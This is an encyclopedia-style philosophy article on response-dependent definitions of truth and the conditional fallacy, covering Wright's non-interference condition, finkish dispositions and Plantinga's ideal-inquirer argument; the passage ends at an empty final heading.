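# Response-dependent definitions of truth and the conditional fallacy

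## What does it mean to define truth by what judges would say?

Under a response-dependent definition of truth, a claim is true if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would judge it true. Philosophers have defended such definitions for claims about color, moral value and people's intentions, and a few have defended one for truth in general. These definitions face a well-known difficulty called the conditional fallacy, which arises because putting judges in suitable conditions can change the fact they are supposed to judge.

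### Color, shape and piety

The idea comes from an old distinction between primary qualities, such as shape, extension, motion, solidity and number, and secondary qualities, such as color, taste, smell and sound. A square tabletop is square even when no one is in the room, and someone who studies it in good light can still be wrong about its shape. A tomato's redness, however, seems to have something to do with how the tomato looks to people. It is hard to see how a tomato could look red to every normal observer in daylight and yet really be green.

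John Locke gave primary and secondary qualities their names in the seventeenth century, although Galileo Galilei, Robert Boyle and René Descartes drew similar distinctions under other labels, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. Locke's discussion fills just over ten pages of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, and Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls it the most influential treatment in the history of philosophy. But it did not settle much, and Wilson recalls John Mackie's remark from 1976 that philosophers widely believed Locke was wrong about these qualities, whatever he had said about them.

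The modern debate takes its main question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates presses Euthyphro to explain what piety is. In the translation that Perseus hosts, Euthyphro proposes that what is dear to the gods is holy and what is not dear to them is unholy. The gods quarrel, so Socrates amends the proposal to cover only what all of them love. He then asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

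Both answers are compatible with the same biconditional (a statement of the form "A if and only if B"), namely that an act is pious if and only if all the gods love it. Someone who accepts this could think either that the gods are excellent detectors of a piety that was already there or that piety consists in being loved by the gods. Modern philosophers usually name the first view after Socrates and the second after Euthyphro. This doesn't quite match the dialogue, where Euthyphro grants that the gods love the pious because it is pious. He therefore ends up in an apparent contradiction, as the summary in Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro* recounts.

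The British philosopher Crispin Wright calls this disagreement the Euthyphro contrast. The dispute is over what he calls the order of determination, meaning which side of a true biconditional explains the other. The contrast also applies to color and shape. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, compares two biconditionals. Something is square if and only if it is disposed to look square to normal people in normal conditions, and something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to them in those conditions. Even if both are true, it is natural to think that people's judgments about squareness reflect a fact that was fixed without them, while their judgments about redness help to fix what counts as red. The truth of the biconditional does not decide between these readings, and Wright has devised separate tests that do.

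### The plain biconditional

With judgments in place of the gods' love, and any claim at all in place of the claim that an act is pious, the general formula is:

P is true if and only if, were C to hold, judges would judge that P.

In symbols:

P ↔ (C □→ J(P))

Wright calls a formula of this shape a "basic equation". The name "plain biconditional" distinguishes it from the amended versions that philosophers have since proposed. The symbolic line has "P" where the English has "P is true". The two are interchangeable here because "the tomato is red" is true exactly when the tomato is red.

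P is the claim whose truth is in question, and J(P) is the response, here a judgment that P. The response can also be something other than a judgment. A joke might be funny because it amuses people, and a smell might be nauseating because it makes them feel sick. Philosophers use "response-dependent" for the whole family and, following Wright, "judgment-dependent" for the cases where the response is a judgment that the claim is true. The narrower notion applies more widely than it seems to. The response that matters most directly for red is an experience, the tomato's looking red. But Hindriks (2006) points out in *Acceptance-dependence* that judgment matters at least indirectly even here, because if red is response-dependent, a normal person who forms a judgment about it in normal conditions cannot be mistaken.

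C stands for the favorable conditions, in which the judgment is supposed to be authoritative. The restriction is needed because nobody thinks that everything that ever seems red to someone is red. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's conditions for color require the surface to be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object is in question, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight and a clear head, understand the color concept, and have no doubts about whether these conditions are met. The conditions are deliberately ordinary, because if C meant only "whatever conditions would lead people to judge correctly", the biconditional would be true of every subject matter, including squareness, and would tell us nothing about any of them.

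The formula concerns what judges *would* say, so it can apply to things that no one has examined. A tomato that ripened and rotted in an abandoned greenhouse was red, because an observer who had been there in good light would have judged it so. Hindriks contrasts this with concepts that depend on responses people actually have. In a hypothetical game, a team scores a goal if and only if the referee calls one. A goal called by a bribed referee who doesn't believe in it still counts, and if the referee never calls a goal, there is none, whatever the referee would have said from a better position on the field. On the views that Johnston and Wright developed, color does not depend on actual responses in this way.

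"If C were to hold, judges would judge that P" is a counterfactual conditional, which David Lewis symbolized with the box-arrow, □→. On the most popular account, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the truth of a counterfactual depends on possible situations ranked by how close they are to the actual one. Lewis took closeness to be similarity. For example, "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all the closest situations in which it drops. These are otherwise like ours. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out, nobody assesses this counterfactual by imagining that bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass or that a wizard makes it indestructible. Adding something to the if-clause can therefore change whether a counterfactual is true. A dry match would have lit if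 someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. The account also covers if-clauses that happen to be true. No situation is closer to the actual one than itself, so if the glass did drop and did not break, the counterfactual is false.

Defenders of these definitions want the biconditional to be more than true. They want it to hold a priori, so that anyone who has the concepts can know it by reflection, or to hold necessarily, so that no possible situation is an exception, and many want both. They ask for this because a biconditional can be true by luck. Human eyes are reliable about simple shapes, so a well-lit object in plain view may be square if and only if it looks square to ordinary people. But we know that from experience, and nobody could work it out from the concept of a square. If the judgments of suitable people are part of what it is to be red,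 by contrast, anyone who understands the word "red" should be able to see the link between those judgments and being red. However, the claim that a biconditional holds necessarily is false if there is even one possible situation, however odd, in which one side is true and the other false.

### One subject matter or all truth

Most response-dependent definitions cover a single subject matter. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in a symposium on value, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). All three contributors discussed the proposal that to be valuable is to be something people would take a favorable attitude toward under suitable conditions. Michael Smith's contribution shows why someone might want such a theory. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to be necessarily connected with motivation, since it would be strange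 to deliberate about what is desirable and then not care at all about the answer. Yet motivation requires desire, and believing something is different from wanting something. If the belief that an act is right is a belief about what people would want under suitable conditions, its connection with desire looks less mysterious.

The choice of response matters when defining value. A philosopher can define the good as what people would approve of in conditions C, or as what they would *judge to be good* in conditions C. The first definition explains goodness in other terms, but the second has "good" on both sides, so it cannot teach the concept to anyone who lacks it. Wright does not mind this, because the aim is to describe how judgment and fact are related, which can be informative without reducing one to the other. Yates agrees that such circularity need not be vicious but raises a different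 problem. The obvious explanation of how we could know the biconditional a priori is that its two sides express the same concept, and they cannot do that if one side contains the concept as a part. Yates thinks it likely that all the circular biconditionals, if true, can be known only from experience.

Defining moral value this way also faces an objection that has less force for color. Simon Blackburn observed that if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, that would not make it permissible; people would have become worse. A common reply is to define the judges by people's *actual* present dispositions, so that a later change in their sentiments would not change the moral facts.

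Someone can accept a response-dependent account of color or value without taking a position on truth in general. They can hold that redness depends on how things look to us and also that the number of stars in a distant galaxy does not depend on what anyone would judge. Yates explicitly says that whether best opinion determines the truths of one domain is independent of whether it determines truth itself.

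The attempt to define all truth in this way is usually named after the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote that by truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed by all who investigate". On the usual modern reading, a claim is true if and only if investigators would believe it if they pursued inquiry to an ideal limit, where they had all the relevant information and had reasoned about it as well as possible. In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Wright (2000) warns that Peirce may never have held this view. Peirce's passage is about what *will* happen, and he seems to have thought that science would inevitably reach a consensus. The modern "Peircean" allows that inquiry may never get anywhere near its limit and speaks only of what people would believe if it did. Wright found a remark in Peirce's other writings that comes closer to the modern view, but did not know of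 any unmistakable statement of it.

The other standard source is Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which describes truth as an idealization of rational acceptability. On this account, a statement is true if it would be justified under epistemically ideal conditions. Putnam compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about although no one can make one. He offered the account as an informal elucidation of truth, not a formal definition. Its two central ideas are that truth does not depend on the justification we have here and now, though it does depend on the possibility of some justification, and that we expect truth to be stable, so that inquiry converges.

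Many readers took this to be the Peircean view, and Putnam objected in 1990 that it was not. There is no single situation, Putnam wrote, that would be ideal for settling every question at once. For the claim that there is a chair in my study, a very good situation is to be in the study with the lights on, with working eyes and an unconfused mind, and to look. That is a poor position from which to settle a question in quantum mechanics. Wright accordingly distinguishes two biconditionals:

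- **Peircean:** P is true if and only if, were someone to appraise P under conditions U, P would be believed, where U is one comprehensive ideal limit of inquiry for all claims.
- **Putnamian:** P is true if and only if, were someone to appraise P under conditions good enough for claims on that topic, P would be believed.

Putnam also rejected the single limit for a logical reason, which is that verifying some claims makes it impossible to verify others. If inquirers at the limit established that no one will ever verify or falsify a particular statement, they could not also establish whether it is true. Wright does not find this argument convincing as it stands, because it is a problem only for someone who assumes that the unverifiable statement is still either true or false. A person who defines truth by what inquirers would believe has good reason not to assume that.

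Wright is also not confident that Putnam held the topic-by-topic version. In the same preface, Putnam went no further than denying that truth "totally outruns the possibility of justification", a much vaguer claim than a biconditional, and Wright suspects that no exact formulation satisfied Putnam at the time. By the early 1990s, Putnam had given up defending views in this tradition. The two biconditionals are therefore best treated as clear positions to examine, regardless of who believed them.

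### Concepts, properties and truth-values

Philosophers who agree that something about color depends on our responses disagree about whether it is concepts, properties, or the truth or falsity of claims. Concepts are what we think with, while properties are features of things themselves. Different concepts can refer to the same property. Being water and being H₂O are the same property, but people had the concept of water for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of H₂O.

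Johnston's 1989 definition counts a concept as response-dependent if it is bound up with concepts of our responses under specified conditions. By 1998 Johnston was writing about response-dependent properties. According to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), the theory behind this is that the property of being red is a disposition to look red in suitable conditions, much as fragility is a disposition to break. Johnston also raised the main objection to this theory. We ordinarily say that a tomato looks red *because* it is red, meaning that its color causes the look. If its being red just is its disposition to look red, then its looking red is a manifestation of that disposition, and it is not clear that any causal explanation is left.

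Philip Pettit, partly in joint work with Frank Jackson, treats response-dependence as a feature of concepts rather than of the properties they refer to. The word "red" may refer to an entirely physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. Our responses explain why it refers to that property and not another. People learn the word from how things look to them, notice when their verdicts differ, and discount the circumstances that produce the disagreements, such as dim light. The word refers to whatever property makes things look red in the remaining circumstances. The biconditional can therefore hold a priori even though redness itself does not depend on us. Yates thinks the point of response-dependence is to say something about the properties, and so regards this as a different theory from the traditional one.

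Wright usually asks whether the best judgments in an area of discourse determine which of its claims are true. This version is the easiest to extend from color to truth in general, because it is already about claims and does not require a special property, such as redness, for the judgments to determine.

### Why define truth this way?

Such definitions are attractive partly because they make knowledge easier to explain. If moral facts existed independently of human responses, we would need to explain how people ever came to detect them, and it is not obvious how. If moral value is a disposition to produce certain responses in us, we learn about it by having those responses in the right conditions. Yates notes that this explains both what moral values are and how anyone knows about them. The facts are still real, because things really have dispositions to affect us, just as like charges really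 have a disposition to repel. They are also more than mere opinion, because people can be mistaken about them. A color-blind person, or anyone choosing a shirt in the dark, can be wrong about a color because the color is not defined by that person's judgment.

For truth in general, the motive is different. Putnam was arguing against a position he called metaphysical realism, on which the world and the truth about it are wholly independent of our ways of finding out. Its clearest consequence, according to Wright, is that a theory could be entirely false even if it fit every observation anyone could make and no standard we use for assessing theories gave us any reason to change it. Whether our best methods led to the truth would then be a matter of luck, and we could never find out whether they had.

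A definition of truth by ideal judgment rules out false statements in a perfect theory. The merits of such a theory would be evident in conditions ideal for appraising theories, so inquirers in those conditions would believe each statement in it. The biconditional makes that belief sufficient for truth, so every statement in the theory is true. The same reasoning applies to the topic-by-topic version.

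One worry is that this definition makes truth too dependent on us. Putnam later gave the example of Lizzie Borden, whose father and stepmother were killed with an axe in Massachusetts in 1892. It may well be true that she killed them even if no one can ever establish it. A defender of the biconditional can answer that someone in the house at the time would have known. The definition excludes truths that even suitably placed judges would miss, but only if placing the judges there leaves the facts unchanged.

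## What is the conditional fallacy?

A philosopher commits the conditional fallacy by analyzing a claim with a counterfactual and overlooking that the counterfactual's condition, if it held, could change whether the claim is true. In the formula P ↔ (C □→ J(P)), the left side concerns the actual situation, while the right side concerns what suitable judges would find if C held. Often C doesn't actually hold. If bringing about C would change whether P is true, the judges would report the changed fact instead of the actual one. Most checking doesn't change the facts, as when someone switches on a light to look for a chair, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

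### A red chameleon in the dark

Suppose that a chameleon, like one in a cartoon, turns the color of whatever it sits on, but only once it sees the surface. It is red and is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If someone switched on a good light, it would turn green at once, but no one does, so it stays red.

On the ordinary view that things keep their colors when the lights go out, the chameleon is red. Defenders of the plain biconditional should agree, since they count an unseen tomato as red. Let P be "the chameleon is red", and let C be Wright's conditions for color. In the closest situation in which C holds, the light is good and the chameleon has the same reflexes it has now.

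| | Actual situation | Closest situation in which C holds |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Dark | Good |
| Color of the chameleon | Red | Green |
| Observers' judgment | None, since they can't see it | "It is green" |
| "The chameleon is red" | True | False |

The observers in the well-lit situation would not judge that the chameleon is red, so C □→ J(P) is false. But P is true, so the biconditional fails. The biconditional also fails for the claim that the chameleon is green, which is false even though the observers would judge it true.

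The observers are right that the chameleon in front of them is green, so better judges would not help. Sharper eyes or a spectrometer would only make them more certain that it is green. The fallacy therefore differs from plain error, as when a tired observer mistakes a green chameleon for a blue one. It also differs from a change of meaning, as when a judge learns so much about optics that "red" no longer means what it did in the original question.

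If the defender says that the chameleon is green even in the dark, then its color depends on the carpet in a strange way. Carrying it through the dark from the green carpet to a blue one would change it from green to blue without any change in its skin. If the defender instead says that the relevant well-lit situation is one in which the chameleon stays red, then that situation requires an animal with different reflexes. Adding such an animal, like adding bubble wrap around the falling glass, gives us a different counterfactual from the one in the definition.

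An imaginary example is enough to refute a biconditional that is supposed to hold necessarily, so it does not matter that real chameleons do not match carpets. Some real objects do behave in a similar way. Photochromic eyeglass lenses, for example, are clear in a drawer and darken outdoors. Wright's conditions require outdoor light, so observers in those conditions would judge the lenses to be gray, although they are clear in the drawer.

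### Shope's diagnosis

The conditional fallacy gets its name from Robert Shope's 1978 article *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, takes Shope's idea to be that making the if-clause of a counterfactual true can change the case being analyzed. Measurement can raise the same problem. Some patients have normal blood pressure at home but high blood pressure whenever a doctor takes it, so it would be wrong to define their blood pressure at home as the reading a doctor would get.

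Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, cite Shope for a more formal diagnosis. They write that a counterfactual analysis has problems when its if-clause is not always logically independent of the claim it analyzes. For example, the if-clause may entail the claim or its negation. The analysis then tends to have absurd consequences, such as that a claim that could easily have been false is necessary, or that something plainly possible is impossible.

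They illustrate this with the defeasibility theory of knowledge, drawing on Shope's later work from 1983. According to the theory, a person's justified belief is knowledge if and only if it has no defeaters. A defeater is a truth such that, if the person were justified in believing it, they would no longer be justified in the original belief. The theory is plausible in many cases. For example, someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago does not know what time it is, and "the clock has stopped" is a defeater.

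Now suppose that it is raining in Lima and that Ann, who has never thought about Lima's weather, does not believe that it is. If someone asks whether she has that belief, she can surely know that she doesn't. But if Ann were justified in believing that it is raining in Lima, she would have the belief, and she would not be justified in thinking that she lacked it. The fact that it is raining in Lima is therefore a defeater, and on the theory Ann does not know that she lacks the belief. The same reasoning applies to everyone, so on the theory nobody can know that they lack a belief if that belief is true. One can object that people don't always believe what they would be justified in believing, and Brogaard and Salerno present the argument with some reserve. Still, it shows how the problem arises when the theory's test for whether Ann knows what she believes depends on a situation in which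 her beliefs are different.

A general account of the fallacy has to cover causal influence as well as logical dependence. For example, someone's turning on a light implies that a chameleon is green only given how that chameleon reacts to light, not by logic alone.

### Wright's non-interference condition

Wright stated such an account in 2000. It covers any biconditional of this form:

P is true if and only if, were C to hold, M would hold.

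Here M is some indicator of whether P is true, such as the judgment J(P) or the reading on a blood pressure monitor. Wright's condition is that such a biconditional can be a priori only if it is also a priori that bringing about C would not change whether P is true. Likewise, the biconditional can be necessary only if it is also necessary that bringing about C would not change whether P is true.

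Wright argues for this by supposing that P is true but would be false if C held. Since P is true, the biconditional implies that M would hold if C did. So if C held, M would hold while P was false, and M would not indicate whether P was true. If M is the judges' belief that P, the judges would believe something false in the conditions that were meant to make their beliefs authoritative. Conversely, if P is false but would be true if C held, the biconditional implies that the judges would not believe P under C, so they would miss a truth.

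If the judges under C see the chameleon's color correctly, the formula gives the wrong color for the chameleon in the dark. To get the right color, the defender has to suppose that excellent observers in excellent light would judge a green chameleon to be red.

For biconditionals that hold necessarily, we can also derive non-interference directly from the standard account of counterfactuals:

1. Take any possible situation in which C holds. No other situation is as close to it as it is to itself, so C □→ J(P) is true there exactly when the judges there judge that P.
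2. The biconditional P ↔ (C □→ J(P)) holds there too. So wherever C holds, P is true exactly when the judges judge that P.
3. The counterfactuals C □→ J(P) and C □→ P therefore have the same truth-value, because J(P) and P never come apart in the situations that matter to them.
4. Putting one for the other in the original biconditional gives P ↔ (C □→ P).

The last line no longer mentions the judges, and means that P is true if and only if it would be true if C held. Anyone who thinks the plain biconditional is necessary must therefore accept that this equivalence holds in every possible situation. The chameleon is a counterexample, because it is red but would not be red in good light.

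Even if the conditions never produced an actual exception to the biconditional, we could not know a priori that it holds. We know only from experience with pigments, dyes and skins that daylight does not noticeably change the color of most things during a brief look. Nobody can tell by reflection alone that the animal in the next room is not like the chameleon.

Wright adds that switching from the Peircean biconditional to the Putnamian one doesn't help. Putnam's well-lit study, with someone in it looking for a chair, would be a bad situation for finding out whether the study is dark and empty. A defender can choose less intrusive conditions for this claim, such as using a camera that works in the dark. But to make the biconditional a priori for every claim, the defender would have to know a priori that such conditions are always available.

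### Claims about the judges

Some claims are about the judges themselves or the conditions they are in. The if-clause can settle whether these claims are true by logic alone, so no unusual animal is needed.

The claim "I am ideally informed" is false of every human being. But if I were ideally informed and thought clearly about the question, I would judge that I was. The plain biconditional therefore implies that I am ideally informed now. *dispositions and counterfactual* contains a similar objection to theories on which people ought to believe whatever their idealized selves would believe. My idealized self would believe "I am ideal", but it does not follow that I ought to believe it.

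The opposite failure occurs with a claim Wright considers, that ideal conditions for inquiry will never obtain. This may well be true, but thinkers considering it in ideal conditions would not believe it, since they would be in the conditions it rules out. The biconditional would then make the claim false, and we would have learned from a definition of truth that ideal conditions will someday obtain. Alvin Plantinga had earlier used a related substitution to argue that people who define truth this way must accept that ideal inquirers exist.

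More ordinary claims have the same structure. There are presumably many pebbles that no one will ever examine. But if someone did examine one of them in good conditions, that person would not judge that no one will ever examine it. The biconditional therefore implies that someone will eventually examine every pebble on Earth.

This problem arises even with a perfect judge. Wright imagines someone who holds that a claim is true if and only if a unique omniscient being would believe it, if there were one. This definition fails if there is no such being, though it sounds trivial because an omniscient being believes all truths and no falsehoods. It is then true that no such being exists, but an omniscient being would not believe this, because it would believe what would be true *if it existed*, not what is true now. Since the judge is perfectly reliable, the fault must lie in using its beliefs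 about one situation to settle the facts in another.

### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to analyze dispositions, such as solubility and fragility. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that to call a lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if submerged in water anywhere, at any time. More generally, on the simple conditional analysis, something has a disposition if and only if it would respond in a certain way if it underwent a certain stimulus. This analysis has the same form as the plain biconditional, with the stimulus in place of C and the response in place of J(P).

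The best-known counterexample comes from C. B. Martin. According to *Minkish dispositions*, it was folklore for decades before Martin published it in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to transmit electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. If a conductor touched this wire, electricity would flow, so the wire is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead as long as nothing touches it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis explains why the timing matters. The thing has to gain the disposition before the stimulus ends, and it then manifests the disposition at once.

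The device can also work in reverse. In *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, Schrenk (2010) describes an electro-fink connected to a live wire. If a conductor touched the wire, the electro-fink would stop the power and no electricity would flow. According to Schrenk, Martin showed that the counterfactual is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition. Lewis agreed that Martin had refuted the simple analysis, and proposed a more complicated counterfactual instead.

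Mark Johnston described two other cases in 1992, in which the disposition does not change. A fragile glass deforms before it shatters, so packing inside it that prevents it from deforming can let it survive a knock. The glass is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The angel's intervention *mimics* fragility.

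| Case | Has the disposition now? | Would respond to the stimulus? | Would the stimulus change the disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with electro-fink | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live wire with reversed electro-fink | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fragile glass with packing | Yes | No | No |
| Gold chalice with angel | No | Yes | No |

All four cases refute the simple analysis, but only the two wires involve the conditional fallacy in the strict sense, because the stimulus changes the fact in question only in those cases. The glass and the chalice satisfy Wright's non-interference condition, but the biconditional still fails for them. A biconditional must therefore satisfy his condition to be a priori or necessary, but satisfying it is not enough.

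Responses to jokes can go wrong in both of Johnston's ways. Suppose that a joke is funny if and only if people would laugh if someone told it to them. People at a funeral might not laugh at a funny joke, and people who have inhaled laughing gas might laugh at a joke that isn't funny. Telling the joke doesn't change how funny it is in either case.

A defender can deal with these cases by improving the favorable conditions. The audience should be in a relaxed mood and should not have inhaled anything. The list of conditions may be long, and it cannot end with "and nothing else prevents people from responding correctly", because that would make the biconditional trivial. But each addition removes a source of error. Similar improvements don't help with the chameleon, because the observers in good light respond correctly to a color that has changed. Sometimes the judgment itself causes such a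 change, rather than the conditions that make it possible.

The comparison with wires also suggests that the chameleon example may do less damage to the idea behind response-dependence than to the formula. Suppose that being red is a disposition to look red in good light. The chameleon in the dark could have that disposition now and lose it when the light came on, just as the live wire would lose its power when a conductor approached. On this view the chameleon is correctly counted as red, but "is disposed to look red" can't be translated as "would look red if the light were good". A defender who gives up the translation, however, needs another account of dispositions and loses the convenience of a definition that mentions only conditions and judgments.

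### Are conditional analyses hopeless?

Wright reports the general thought behind the phrase "conditional fallacy" as the view that counterfactual analyses are almost always unstable. Such analyses face many counterexamples, but the counterfactual form alone does not cause the trouble, since some biconditionals of this form cannot fail. On the standard account, P is true if and only if P would be true if two plus two were four, because the if-clause is already true and changes nothing, though this biconditional is useless as an analysis of P.

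In *The conditional fallacy*, Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006) deny that conditional analyses are hopeless and that finks provide a general recipe for refuting them. They later compared people who think such analyses are hopeless to someone who concludes from Edmund Gettier's counterexamples that knowledge cannot be any combination of conditions. Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. That refutes one combination, and philosophers went on to propose others. Likewise, a fink refutes a particular conditional analysis, or an analysis that uses a particular kind of conditional.

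Dever and colleagues think the kind of conditional matters here. The standard account assumes that every situation is the closest one to itself, which logicians call strong centering. So whenever A and B are both true, "if A were so, B would be so" is automatically true. This can look wrong. Suppose a truck crosses a sound bridge and the bridge collapses because of a freak gust of wind. By strong centering, it was true that if a truck were to cross, the bridge would collapse, just because both things happened. Dever and colleagues suggest that finks show how much we presuppose about conditionals, and that an analysis might use a "neighborhood" conditional that lacks some of the usual features.

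The derivation of non-interference above uses strong centering in step 1, which infers C □→ J(P) from the premises that C holds and that the judges judge that P. Without strong centering, this inference is invalid, and someone could accept that the plain biconditional is necessary without accepting that C never changes whether P is true.

But giving up strong centering is a poor solution for someone who wants to define truth by judgment. Step 2 used the inference from C and J(P) to C □→ J(P) to show that the judges under C never believe anything false. A defender of the definition wants that result anyway, since it is the reason for calling the conditions favorable. Once we grant that the judges under C are right about P in every possible situation, steps 3 and 4 no longer need strong centering. They need only a conditional on which "if C, the judges would judge that P" and "if C, P would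 be true" have the same truth value when the judges are always right under C. A different conditional may save some analyses of fragility or solubility. In a definition of truth, it would remove the conflict over the chameleon only by allowing the judges to be wrong about what is in front of them, or by changing what it means to say that the chameleon would turn green.

The scope of the fallacy depends on which claims the definition has to cover. Holding a fossil up to the light does not change whether the animal had feathers, so the fallacy poses little threat to a biconditional restricted to feathers in the Jurassic. A definition of color must cover tomatoes, but also chameleons and photochromic lenses, whose color can change with the lighting. A definition of truth in general must also cover claims about whether the judges exist, what they know and whether anyone will ever put them in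 good conditions.

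## If truth is what ideal inquirers would believe, must ideal inquirers exist?

Alvin Plantinga argued in his 1982 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *How to Be an Anti-Realist*, that if truth is what ideal inquirers would believe, then ideal inquirers already exist. He credited the idea behind the argument to Ernest Sosa. An anti-realist, in this debate, holds that truth cannot be completely beyond what inquirers could find out. Plantinga's argument applies most directly to the Peircean biconditional, which refers to one ideal limit of inquiry for all claims.

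Plantinga concluded that an anti-realist should believe in God, and did not want to refute anti-realism. Conditions can be ideal for inquiry only if someone is there to inquire, but human beings might never have existed, and none of them is ideally informed. The blogger exapologist (2009) quotes the end of the address, where Plantinga says that people can sensibly be anti-realists "by being theists" and accepts that truth depends on a mind because, necessarily, a proposition is true if and only if God believes it.

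### The derivation

Suppose ideal conditions held. It would then be true that they held, so by the definition, ideal inquirers would believe it. The definition also implies that whatever inquirers would believe under ideal conditions is true now. So ideal conditions hold now.

Wright turned this into a simpler derivation than Plantinga's. Let C be the claim that ideal conditions obtain. The symbol □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

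1. □(P ↔ (C □→ J(P))). This is the definition, for any claim P. It is supposed to explain the concept of truth, so it should hold necessarily.
2. Suppose that ◇(C & ¬J(C)). In other words, there is a possible situation in which conditions are ideal but the inquirers do not judge that they are.
3. In that situation C is true, but C □→ J(C) is false, because its if-clause is true there and the rest is false.
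4. ¬◇(C & ¬J(C)). Line 3 contradicts line 1 with C in place of P, so the supposition in line 2 is wrong.
5. □(C → J(C)). If C never holds without J(C), then necessarily, if C holds, J(C) does too.
6. C □→ J(C). If ideal conditions obtained, the inquirers would judge that they did.
7. C. This follows from line 6 and the definition, with C in place of P again.

The conclusion is plainly false, and Peirceans do not think that ideal conditions obtain. The derivation also works against some other theories of truth. A coherence theorist might say that a claim is true if and only if it would fit with the most comprehensive coherent set of beliefs, if someone had such a set. The same seven lines then imply that someone already has such a set.

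Critics have focused on the step from line 5, a necessary conditional, to line 6, a counterfactual. According to line 5, no possible situation contains ideal conditions without the corresponding judgment. Line 6 concerns only the closest situations in which conditions are ideal. If some possible situations contain ideal conditions, line 5 covers the closest of them, and line 6 follows. If none do, line 5 is only vacuously true, and the status of line 6 is less clear.

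Plantinga's own version has a stronger conclusion because it also uses the characteristic principle of the modal logic S4, that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. By this principle, line 5 is necessary. Line 6 follows from line 5, and line 7 follows from line 6 and the definition, so they are necessary too. Ideal conditions therefore obtain, and an ideal inquirer exists, in every possible situation. Wright leaves this out because it is bad enough for the anti-realist if ideal conditions obtain at all.

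Wright also does not think that the argument supports theism. It seems a truism that the true claims are those an omniscient being would believe, and the derivation, applied to this truism, proves that such a being exists. Plantinga might welcome that conclusion, but a proof of God's existence should not be so easy, and Wright blames the conditional fallacy.

Neil Tennant and Leonard Jacuzzo raised a more technical worry, which Brogaard and Salerno report in a note. It may take infinitely many sentences to say that conditions are ideal, which would leave no single claim to substitute for P. But then the anti-realist could not state the definition precisely either.

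### Giving up half of the definition

In its last step, the derivation moves from what inquirers would believe to what is true, which is the right-to-left direction of the biconditional. Wright considers an anti-realist who gives up this direction and holds only that if a claim is true, ideal inquirers would believe it. The derivation then stops at line 6. But this anti-realist has to allow that ideal inquirers might believe falsehoods, so a theory could be ideal and still false, which Putnam wanted to rule out.

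The weaker view also has the absurd consequence, as in Wright's other example, that ideal conditions will someday exist. Ideal inquirers would not believe that such conditions will never exist, so the half of the definition that the anti-realist has kept makes it false that they never will. But a definition can't guarantee this, because whether inquiry ever reaches its limit depends on what people do and how long they survive.

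An anti-realist could instead keep only the other half of the definition, that whatever ideal inquirers would believe is true. But ideal inquirers would presumably believe that their conditions were ideal, so it again follows that conditions are ideal now. This half, like the first, therefore can't safely be applied to all claims.

### Changing the logic

Some anti-realists have independent reasons to reject classical logic. The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that if a claim can be true only when someone could in principle recognize its truth, we have no guarantee that every claim is either true or false. Intuitionistic logic therefore lacks the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", and does not let us infer P from "it is not the case that not P". This affects the step from line 4 to line 5. If C never holds without J(C), an intuitionist can infer that when C holds, J(C) is not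 false, but cannot infer that J(C) is true.

Brogaard and Salerno derive line 5 differently. Suppose C holds. Then, by the definition, C □→ J(C) is true, and since C holds, J(C) holds too. So if C, then J(C), and this conditional is necessary because it follows from a necessary definition. Intuitionists can accept this reasoning, so switching to intuitionistic logic does not block the derivation.

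The step from line 5 to line 6 is more open to doubt. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual with an impossible if-clause is automatically true, because it could not fail in any possible situation. The step is then valid even if ideal conditions are impossible. But many philosophers reject this part of the account. Moretti's *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy* (2008) gives the example of squaring the circle, which is impossible. "If Katie were to square the circle, we would be surprised" seems true, while "if Katie were to square the circle, we would not be surprised" seems false.

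One alternative is that all counterfactuals with impossible if-clauses are false. Brogaard and Salerno show that this would not help the anti-realist. Suppose that ideal conditions are impossible, so that "not C" is true. On this view, "If C held, inquirers would judge that not C" is false. By the definition, "not C" is then not true, which contradicts the supposition. So ideal conditions must be possible, and line 6 follows from line 5 after all.

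The more plausible alternative is that some of these counterfactuals are true and others false, as the examples about Katie suggest. On this view, line 5 does not guarantee line 6. But to block Wright's derivation, a Peircean would also have to hold that the ideal limit of inquiry is impossible. Otherwise line 6 follows from a weaker principle, on which a necessary conditional implies the counterfactual when its if-clause is possible. Moretti thinks anti-realists should probably accept this principle. A Peircean might accept that the limit is impossible, but truth would then depend on what people would believe in an impossible situation, and it is hard to see how we could ever tell what they would believe.

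### One set of ideal conditions or many

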